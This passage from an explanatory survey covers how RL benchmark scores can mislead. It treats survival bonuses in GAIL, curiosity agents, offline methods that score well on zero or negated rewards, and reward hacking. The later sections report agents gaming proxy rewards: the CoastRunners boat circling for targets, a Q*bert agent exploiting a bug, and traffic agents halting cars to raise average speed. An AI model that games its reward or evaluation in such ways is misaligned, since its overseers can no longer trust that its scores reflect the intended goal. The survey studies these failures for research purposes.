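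Ellis and colleagues then changed the benchmark. Their new version, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions in each episode. It also gives each unit type its real sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range for units that fight at close quarters. The rules of battle are unchanged. Random starts did little to stop memorisation in Atari, where waiting between 0 and 30 frames gives only 31 possible openings. SMACv2 has far too many openings for a single schedule of actions to fit them all.

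The SMACv2 experiments compared QMIX, MAPPO and two other methods with a version of MAPPO that received no observations, training each for 10 million steps with three seeds. The version without observations failed on every SMACv2 map, including maps where QMIX and MAPPO won often. Earlier papers had reported near-perfect win rates on most SMAC battles, which left little room for one method to beat another. On SMACv2, QMIX was far ahead of MAPPO on two maps and finished about level on most of the rest, though MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped.

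### Robots that walk without looking

The simulated robots in Gym start each episode in almost the same pose, so an open-loop policy might work there too. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried a very simple one. Each joint swings back and forth according to

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

where $q_i$ is the target angle of joint $i$, and $a_i$, $\varphi_i$ and $b_i$ set the size, timing and centre of its swing. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed during half of the cycle and at another during the other half, and all the joints share these two speeds. A search algorithm tries different settings and keeps those with higher returns. Nothing in the formula depends on where the robot is or whether it is falling over, so a computer could work out every target angle before the episode begins.

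Raffin and colleagues compared these oscillators with PPO, SAC, ARS and DDPG, the older method that TD3 builds on. They used five Gym robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer), ten seeds and a million steps of training. Overall, the oscillators did about as well as PPO and better than ARS and DDPG. SAC was clearly the best, except on Swimmer. The oscillators needed about a dozen adjustable parameters per robot, roughly 800 times fewer than PPO and 27,000 times fewer than SAC.

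The oscillators had some advantages in this comparison. A low-level controller turned their target angles into torques, and such controllers normally measure the joints to correct errors. Target angles also make standing easier, as in Reda and colleagues' experiments, so some of the oscillators' success may come from the different action set. The formula has a walking rhythm built in, which the other methods had to learn. Even so, a policy with no information about whether Hopper is upright made it hop, so a PPO-level score on these tasks is weak evidence that a method has learned to balance.

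In further tests, Raffin and colleagues added noise to one of the robot's sensors, and SAC's performance fell sharply. When they trained SAC with that noise, it learned to do without the sensor, which suggests that the sensor had never been necessary. Sensor faults did not affect the oscillators, but random pushes about 50 times per episode made them perform worse too, because they could not use observations to react.

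The last experiment used a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. The team trained SAC and the oscillators for a million steps each in simulation, then ran the resulting policies on the robot for ten episodes.

| Average speed (metres per second) | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 |

SAC had learned to send rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but not on real motors. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulator during training or rewarding smooth movement, so the result does not show that SAC is unsuitable for real robots. But it shows that an open-loop policy is not always fragile. The Brute stores thousands of moves that must each happen on time, so one delay can spoil all the rest. The oscillators repeat one smooth movement described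 by fewer than 25 numbers, so a late or shortened step probably does little harm to the next.

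## Methods that score well without the true reward

Raffin and colleagues' oscillators made robots walk without any observations of the robots' state. Other methods, in imitation learning, curiosity-driven exploration and offline learning, have scored well without the reward that defines the task. In each case, part of the score came from the environment's rules or the recorded data, and the rule for ending an episode often mattered most.

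### Imitation without an expert

Imitation methods learn from recordings of an expert and do not use the environment's reward. The simplest, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It tends to fail when there are few recordings, because small errors lead the policy into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, known as GAIL, that compares the policy's overall behaviour with the expert's. It trains two networks in turn. The first, a discriminator, takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the expert. A reinforcement learning method then trains the second network, the policy, with a reward for resembling the expert, commonly

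$$r(s,a) = -\log\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr)$$

Ideally, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance. $D$ is then 0.5, and the agent receives a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at every step.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested an untrained discriminator with its output fixed at 0.5. The policy then received a reward of $\log 2$ at every step, whatever it did, and trained without using the expert's recordings. It still reached about 1,000 points on Gym's Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which did use the recordings. Cloning was at a disadvantage because the experiments kept only every twentieth step of each recording. With complete recordings, it does about as well as GAIL.

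A constant positive reward that stops when the robot falls is a survival bonus. Kostrikov and colleagues do not describe how the robot moved, but 1,000 points is about what Hopper earns by standing still for a full episode.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

If an episode lasts $T$ steps and every step earns the same reward $c$, the discounted return is

$$G(T) = c\,\frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

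The return grows with $T$ when $c$ is positive, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going, and if $c$ is negative it gains by ending the episode. The same applies when rewards vary between steps, because standard code counts everything after the end of an episode as zero. An extra step therefore raises the return if its reward is positive and lowers it if negative.

Because $D$ lies between 0 and 1, GAIL's usual reward is never negative, and another common choice, $\log D$, is never positive. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, and a good imitator has $D = 0.5$ at every step while a poor one has $D = 0.2$.

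| Task | Reward | Good imitator | Poor imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a block, which takes the expert 20 steps | $-\log(1-D)$ | Arrives after 20 steps: 12.6 | Hovers for 1,000 steps: 22.3 |
| Hop for 1,000 steps | $\log D$ | Hops to the end: −69.3 | Falls after 10 steps: −15.4 |

The poor imitator earns more in both cases. Swapping the two reward formulas would put the good imitator ahead in both, but a researcher has to know whether the task rewards long or short episodes to choose the right formula. DIAYN's $\log p(z)$ term posed the same problem.

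A trained discriminator does not necessarily correct this. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy moves from state 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps for both the expert and the looping policy, so the best possible discriminator gives it $D = 0.5$. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping policy's, so it gets $D = 2/3$. The move from 2 back to 1 gets $D = 0$.

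In natural logarithms, the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. For the expert's route to earn more than the loop, the first move's reward would have to be less than about 2% of the last move's. Looping more often does not make the first move look less like the expert's, because that move still accounts for half of all steps.

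Ho and Ermon derived GAIL for behaviour that continues forever. The bias appears when researchers apply it to episodes that end and their code implicitly assigns zero reward to everything afterwards.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by letting the discriminator judge the end of the episode too. They treat a finished episode as entering an extra state, called an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. In the policy's input, one additional number marks this state, and all the others are zero. The discriminator learns a reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ for it from the expert's episodes and the policy's. If the last real step earns $r_{\text{last}}$, the return from that step becomes

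$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^3\, r_{\text{abs}} + \cdots$$

If the expert finishes quickly, the state after finishing resembles the expert's data and earns a high reward. If the expert never falls, the state after a fall doesn't resemble that data and earns almost nothing under the usual reward formula. The discounted rewards for remaining in the state after the episode ends add up to $\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, but training was much less stable when Kostrikov and colleagues used that total directly.

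They tested the correction on a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. The agent learned quickly with the correction, but with the usual positive reward and no correction it failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

The constant reward accounts for only about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, so the experiment does not show that GAIL learns nothing from the demonstrations. But a score of 1,000 on Hopper is not evidence that a GAIL policy can imitate the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about positive rewards in general, because the reinforcement learning method can often solve such a task with them regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

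### Playing Atari out of curiosity

Curiosity-driven methods usually add a bonus to the game's own reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the game's reward and trained agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The bonus at each step was the error of a network $f$ that tried to predict what would happen next:

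$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ turns the next screen into a shorter description. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. In one version, $\phi$ was a network with fixed random weights. In another, $\phi$ was trained so that the agent's last action could be inferred from its descriptions, which favours things the agent can control. Both versions used PPO to train the policy.

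Agents using the learned description scored more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those using random weights did so in 70%. Beating random play is a weak test, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on game points.

A reward for staying alive could have explained this result too. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They therefore hid the end of each episode from the learning method. When the agent lost its last life, the method treated the restarted game as the next step and kept counting future rewards.

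The agents still learned to avoid dying. Losing a game returns the agent to the opening screens, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little curiosity reward there. Suppose a familiar screen earns 0.1 and an unfamiliar one earns 1, and the agent needs 100 steps to get back to where it died. With $\gamma = 0.99$, dying then reduces its discounted curiosity reward by about 57. In Breakout, hitting bricks also leaves increasingly complicated patterns that are harder to predict, so much the same play earns both points and curiosity reward.

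Burda and colleagues suggest that many human-designed games have this property because their designers introduce new things gradually as the player improves. That would weaken the case for Atari as an independent benchmark. The games' programmers also chose to send losing players back to the start. If a game moved them to an unfamiliar level instead, the same agent would have a reason to lose.

A curious agent also made progress outside Atari, discovering 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. when it trained on many copies of the game at once. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator stopped working properly. But Burda and colleagues report that in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can score worse than random play.

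The larger limitation is that an agent can earn curiosity reward indefinitely from truly random events, because no amount of training makes them predictable. Burda and colleagues did not see this in the games, so they built a maze with nine rooms and a single reward at the far end. PPO without curiosity never found the reward, while PPO with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

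Sticky actions probably stalled BYOL-Explore in the same way. The curiosity results on Atari therefore depend partly on the games being predictable and partly on how they treat losing players. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cited both the Atari and the Hopper results as reasons to test such methods in Minecraft.

### Offline learning with zero rewards

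Offline methods learn from recorded experience, so the way researchers collected the recordings can also reveal the goal. A common benchmark for these methods is D4RL, a set of recordings from simulated robots, mazes and other tasks that researchers released in 2020. For Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it has recordings of five kinds:

- random: a policy that acts at random
- medium: a partly trained policy
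- medium-replay: the experience gathered while training that policy
- medium-expert: a mixture of medium and expert recordings
- expert: a fully trained policy

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) tested four offline methods on recorded data in which every reward was replaced with zero or with the average reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) gives the results for one of them, AWR, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to high returns. On Hopper's medium data, AWR scored 1,152 with the true rewards, 1,193 with the average reward and 964 with zeros.

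The true rewards mattered more in two mazes, where the recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places and so do not reveal which place is the goal. With a constant or zero reward, AWR's score fell by nearly half in the smaller maze and by about three-quarters in the larger one.

Shin and colleagues explain the results on expert data by showing that AWR becomes behavioural cloning when all rewards are zero. If an expert made all the recordings, copying them should be enough to score well. But with the true rewards, AWR scored only 468 on HalfCheetah's expert data, far below its 4,096 on the medium data. It was not reproducing the expert even with the true rewards, so its similar score without them is weak support for this explanation.

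### Sixteen thousand agents

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test. They trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, with five offline methods on data from D4RL and Meta-World. Besides the true rewards, they used three kinds of wrong reward: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward multiplied by −1, which rewards a robot for doing the opposite of what the designers wanted.

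The table shows the results on Hopper's medium data, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The recorded behaviour scores 44.3, and behavioural cloning scores 53.3.

| Method | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
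| IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |

ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one. The policies it trained on wrong rewards also kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 steps with the true reward and 457 in the recordings. Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent experience and a requested return, scored about the same whatever the rewards were, so the true rewards cannot explain its lead of about nine points over behavioural cloning.

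PSPI, CQL and ATAC lead by more than 20 points with the true reward and by a similar margin with the negated reward. A researcher who used this dataset to find the methods that make the best use of rewards could therefore have reached much the same conclusion with the negated reward.

### Pessimism and length bias

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that offline methods can't test their estimates by acting in the environment. A method that can act there soon corrects an overestimate of an action's value, because it tries the action and gets a poor result. An offline method that overestimates an action missing from the data may build its whole policy around the mistake. Many offline methods therefore assume that unfamiliar actions turn out badly, an assumption called pessimism.

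Li and colleagues illustrate it with PEVI, a simple method that keeps a table of values. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state and action, it calculates

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \text{average of } \bigl[r + \hat{V}(s')\bigr] - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the action appears in the data at that step, $\hat{V}(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. An action with no recordings gets a value $V_{\min}$ that is lower than any return the agent could otherwise expect.

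Li and colleagues applied PEVI to a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. In 100 of the 500 episodes in the data, the agent took the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it touched the lava. Touching the lava ended the episode, whereas an agent that reached the key stayed there until the time limit of 20 steps, so the successful episodes were longer. They call this link between an episode's length and its quality length bias.

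Behavioural cloning copied the most common behaviour and walked into the lava. PEVI took the best route to the key with the true rewards and with all three kinds of wrong reward.

The negated rewards, which give 1 point for touching the lava and take 1 away for reaching the key, show why. No recording continues after the lava, so with $\beta = 1$ and 15 steps remaining, PEVI assigns the rest of the episode its minimum value, which is −17 under Li and colleagues' settings. Touching the lava is therefore worth about −16. The steps after reaching the key appear in 100 recordings, so PEVI subtracts only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ for each. Reaching the key is worth about −2.5, ignoring the small reward for each move. The penalty for leaving the recorded data outweighs the reward for touching the lava.

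Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, though it is a consequence of the calculation and requires no wish to survive. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \le 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $c$ is 1 for any state and action that the data do not cover and 0 otherwise. In words, the method maximises the reward it is given while staying within the recorded data for the whole episode. If every policy that can do this is a good one, even a wrong reward leads to a good policy. Behavioural cloning also chooses recorded actions, but it does not look ahead to see whether they lead to a dead end.

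On Hopper, the early termination rule creates the length bias. A recording stops when the robot falls, so the data doesn't include what happens afterward. In the medium data, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. Li and colleagues also deleted the final step of each fall when they trained on wrong rewards. Otherwise, the methods could have learned that a fall leads to a permanent resting state, which would count as staying within the data.

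That deletion complicates the comparison between methods. On Walker2d's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true rewards and 2.0 with zeros. The missing steps account for this drop, rather than the change in rewards, because CQL scored only 2.1 when Li and colleagues deleted the falls and kept the true rewards. ATAC scored 86.4 in that test, almost the same as with the falls included, so its results are much easier to interpret.

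In Meta-World, too, methods could learn the goal from how episodes ended. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a hand-written policy and 100 by the same policy with noise added. They changed the environment so that an attempt ended as soon as it succeeded and counted as staying at the goal forever, while a failed attempt timed out after 500 steps. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true rewards and between 83% and 92% with wrong ones, compared with 58% for behavioural cloning. They note that the original environment would not generally produce this bias, because all its episodes last 500 steps.

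### Where the effect disappears

HalfCheetah is a useful comparison because its episodes always run the full 1,000 steps, which means a recording's length does not indicate its quality. The table gives ATAC's scores on several datasets.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
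| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |

On HalfCheetah's medium data, ATAC with wrong rewards did little more than imitate the recordings. On the medium-expert mixture, it lost about half its score, because both slow and fast running stay within the data and only the reward distinguishes them. On the expert data, wrong rewards made almost no difference, because the only way to stay within the data is to run like the expert. These results are better evidence for Shin and colleagues' explanation than their own AWR figures.

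The medium-replay data come from many versions of a policy as it learned, so they contain many ways to stay upright. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points. All of its scores were still well above behavioural cloning's, so pessimism helped even with wrong rewards.

These results challenge the common advice to collect data as varied as possible. Varied data can help a method find better policies when the rewards are right, but can also make it easier for the method to learn a bad policy when the rewards are wrong.

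### Measuring the bias in a dataset

Li and colleagues propose a number for how much a dataset helps a method that has the wrong rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\bigl(\hat J^{*} - J_{\text{worst}},\, 0\bigr)}$$

Here $\hat J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible score, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest of the three scores with wrong rewards, all measured by the true reward. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's worst score of 91.5 on Hopper's medium data gives a ratio of $100/8.5 \approx 11.8$. Its worst score on the medium-replay data, 48.1, gives only 1.9. The ratio is infinite if the worst score reaches the best possible score, as happens on the expert data for Hopper and Walker2d.

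The number depends on both the dataset and the method. On Hopper's medium data, CQL's worst score was 36.9, which gives 1.6, while ATAC gives 11.8 on the same data. The number also doesn't measure how much the true reward would have helped. ATAC's figure is 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium data and 1.9 for Hopper's medium-replay data, yet using the worst reward instead of the true one lowered its score by about 10 points on the first and 53 on the second. Reporting the score with each reward is more informative.

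### A flaw or a useful property

Shin and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in the benchmarks. They were developing a method that learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of recorded clips. A good final score is no evidence that such a method has learned the right reward if it would have scored just as well with a reward of zero.

Li and colleagues share this concern about benchmarks but also see a practical use. Rewards are hard to specify, and a company may already have recordings of machines operating safely. A pessimistic method trained on these recordings could learn to behave safely even if the reward were slightly wrong. To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, deleted every unsafe step and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine datasets (one exactly at the limit after rounding), while the best specialised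 method for each dataset did so on seven. But ATAC exceeded the limit by a wide margin on all four tasks that involved moving in a circle.

In the robustness experiments, the agents trained without the true reward, but Li and colleagues used it to tune most of the methods. They chose the settings with the best true scores separately for each dataset and each kind of wrong reward. Someone without the true reward could not do this, so the reported scores are likely to be somewhat optimistic. The search was small, with at most four combinations per method, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

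The recorded data can also lead a method towards the wrong goal. Li and colleagues warn that a method trained on such data may behave badly even with the right rewards, and that relabelling the data may not fix this. For example, if past decisions in the data were biased against a group of people, a pessimistic method will tend to stay close to those decisions.

An engineer with good recordings can benefit from a method that ignores a faulty reward, but a benchmark meant to compare how well methods use rewards should not give a method a high score for ignoring the reward.

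### Training on wrong rewards as a control

Li and colleagues suggest training each method on wrong rewards as well as the true ones. The scores with wrong rewards show what the method can achieve from pessimism and the data alone. On Hopper's medium data, the true reward added nothing to ATAC's score. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data it added at least 45 points, which makes that dataset a much better test of whether ATAC can use a reward.

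Using all three wrong rewards as controls roughly quadruples the number of training runs. Researchers also need to treat the data the same way in every run, or they will confuse the effect of the reward with the effect of deleted steps, as could easily happen with CQL. The equivalent control for GAIL is a fixed discriminator, and random rewards later served a similar purpose for language models trained on mathematics.

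Another solution is to choose tasks where a method cannot infer the goal from the data. Shin and colleagues kept five D4RL datasets on which trivial rewards had reduced AWR's score by about 20% or more on their scale. One of the five is a weak choice, since AWR's printed score on it is 0.3 whether the rewards are true or zero.

Shin and colleagues' new tasks are a stronger test because they use the same recordings for conflicting goals. In one, a pole is hinged to a cart that moves along a track. The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and removed early termination, so every episode lasted 200 steps even if the pole fell. From these recordings, their method learned separate policies for balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise.

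| Goal | Steps achieving it in the recordings | Steps achieving it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23 | 111 |
| Spin clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

A method that ignored the reward would have no way to tell these three tasks apart.

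## Game scores that come apart from the goal

Methods trained on Hopper's recorded data could do well with the wrong reward. A method can also earn a lot of the reward it trained on and still not do what anyone wanted. This can happen whenever the reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. In a repurposed game, the proxy is usually the score, which the game's makers designed for human players.

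### A boat that did not finish the race

The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems race.

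The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The same score had worked for people because they already knew what a race is. A player who starts a racing game wants to reach the finish, and the targets make the trip more interesting. Among such players, a high score probably does go with good racing. The agent had only the score to guide it. Bellemare and colleagues valued the independent origin of Atari games, but independently designed games can still have loopholes that players had no wish to use.

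DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent for the change:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ is the distance a boat has covered along the course and $\gamma = 1$, the rewards and penalties cancel when the boat circles back to where it started. With a target that reappears, however, the boat can collect more reward on every lap.

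### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take an environment, a set of policies and two reward functions, one of them the proxy and the other the true reward. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

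where $J$ is the expected return. In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no two policies in the set are like this, the pair is unhackable.

A hypothetical boat race illustrates the definition. Each target is worth 10 points, and a race ends at the finish line or after 180 seconds. The true return is the share of the course the boat completes. One policy drifts along the first quarter of the course and hits 5 targets. A second reaches the finish in 120 seconds and hits 20. A third hits 5 targets in the first 30 seconds, enters a lagoon a quarter of the way round, and spends the remaining 150 seconds doing 10-second laps there, hitting 3 targets per lap.

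| Policy | Points (proxy) | Course completed (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 50 | 25% |
| Racing | 200 | 100% |
| Circling | 500 | 25% |

Going from drifting to racing improves both the score and progress along the course. Going from racing to circling adds 300 points but cuts progress by three-quarters of the course, so the pair of measures is hackable. If drifting and racing were the only policies in the set, the pair would be unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on which policies are available, and a learning method that never finds the lagoon will not reveal the problem.

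Small changes to the rules can remove the problem. If the targets did not reappear, circling would earn 80 points and racing would score highest. A 400-point bonus for finishing would also put racing ahead, by 600 to 500, but only if races are short. With a limit of 220 seconds, the circling boat would have time for 19 laps and score 620.

Neither repair works once more policies are allowed. Suppose the targets do not reappear, and add a policy that races in 10% of episodes, chosen at random, and drifts in the rest. On average it scores 65 points and completes 32.5% of the course. Circling scores 80 points but completes only 25%, so the pair is hackable again. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives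 every policy the same value. But if the set is finite and its policies do not all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows how hard it is to judge a proxy by eye. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned among the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Counting each room as 1 when the rooms have different values can also be safe or unsafe. It is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

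The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change. Training is unlikely to find that policy. A proxy can therefore be hackable even if a particular method never moves to a policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

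A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), also requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the 2022 one. It fits CoastRunners well with human players as the base policy, because the score is a reasonable measure of how well people race, and a policy that maximises it races worse than they do.

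### A bug in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour, while being chased by enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, a simple search over the weights of a neural network. In each round, the method makes 798 randomly altered copies of the network, plays one episode with each, and moves to a weighted average of the 50 best. It uses only the total score of each episode, so it has no discount factor and does not have to attribute points to particular actions.

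In one training run, the agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The trick was also unreliable. When they tested the same network 30 times, with small differences at the start of the game, 22 tests ended with a low score.

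Another Q*bert agent learned to score points in a loop without exploiting a bug. It waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life to replace the one the agent had just lost.

The training rules allowed this loop. Under DQN's rule about lost lives, the first jump would have ended the training episode, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. They also left rewards unclipped. Their best Space Invaders agent hit every mothership, as one would hope, but they observed that large rewards sometimes drew agents away from a game's main objective. Loops also occur with methods other than evolution strategies. Toromanoff and colleagues reported Atari agents that repeated a poor route for a small, recurring reward in Elevator Action,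 Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

A high score from a single bug can dominate an average across games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their method with a more elaborate evolution strategy from OpenAI on eight games, with three training runs per game. The table shows each method's average raw score across the games, using its best run on each game after the longer training time.

| Games averaged | Simple evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
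|---|---|---|
| All eight | 34,495 | 3,281 |
| Without Q*bert | 1,817 | 1,924 |

The simple method appears to be ten times as good when Q*bert is included but is slightly behind without it. The Q*bert figure of 263,242 is an average over 30 tests, most of which had poor scores.

Scaling each game by a human score would only partly help. Suppose a method matches a human tester on 56 games but, because of a bug, scores 20 times as much as the tester on a 57th. Its mean scaled score is 1.33, a third better than human, while its median is still 1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their 24 pairs of runs separately. The simple method was significantly better in 9 and worse in 7, so they called it competitive and did not claim a tenfold lead.

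### More capable agents, less true reward

A bug like Q*bert's is partly a matter of luck. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether agents consistently hack more as they become more capable. They defined a true reward for each of four environments and built nine proxies that were wrong in plausible ways. Some gave the right things the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored them by the true reward.

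| Environment | What the agent controls | Proxies tested | Proxies where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Some of the cars on a highway | 4 | 3 |
| Covid-19 response | How strict social distancing is | 2 | 1 |
| Riverraid (Atari) | A plane flying along a river | 2 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | Insulin doses for a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five bad cases, all in the traffic and Covid-19 environments, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size because the larger networks had learned a different kind of behaviour.

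In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a side road. The true goal includes short journey times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers a little, while larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. Suppose one car is waiting to join 20 on the highway. If it merges and all 21 travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays stopped and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.6, so the proxy reward is higher even though the waiting car never finishes its journey.

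Changes other than model size also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving the traffic agent finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the Covid-19 task, where the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, better information about infections slightly lowered the true reward.

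The pattern has exceptions. Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. In a second Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran, which is an ideal way to survive without shooting.)

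The glucose result depends on a debatable choice of true reward. Larger networks reduced the proxy, the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true goal as minimizing expected cost, with insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350. At those prices, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. That matters to a patient who struggles to pay, but many patients and doctors would say the larger networks did a better job.

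Checking beforehand that a proxy agrees with the goal would not have caught most of these failures, because the two rewards were positively correlated in nearly all the tasks, even in the behaviour of the trained agents. The correlation was weaker at the end of training than at the start, since training moves a policy towards situations where the two rewards diverge.

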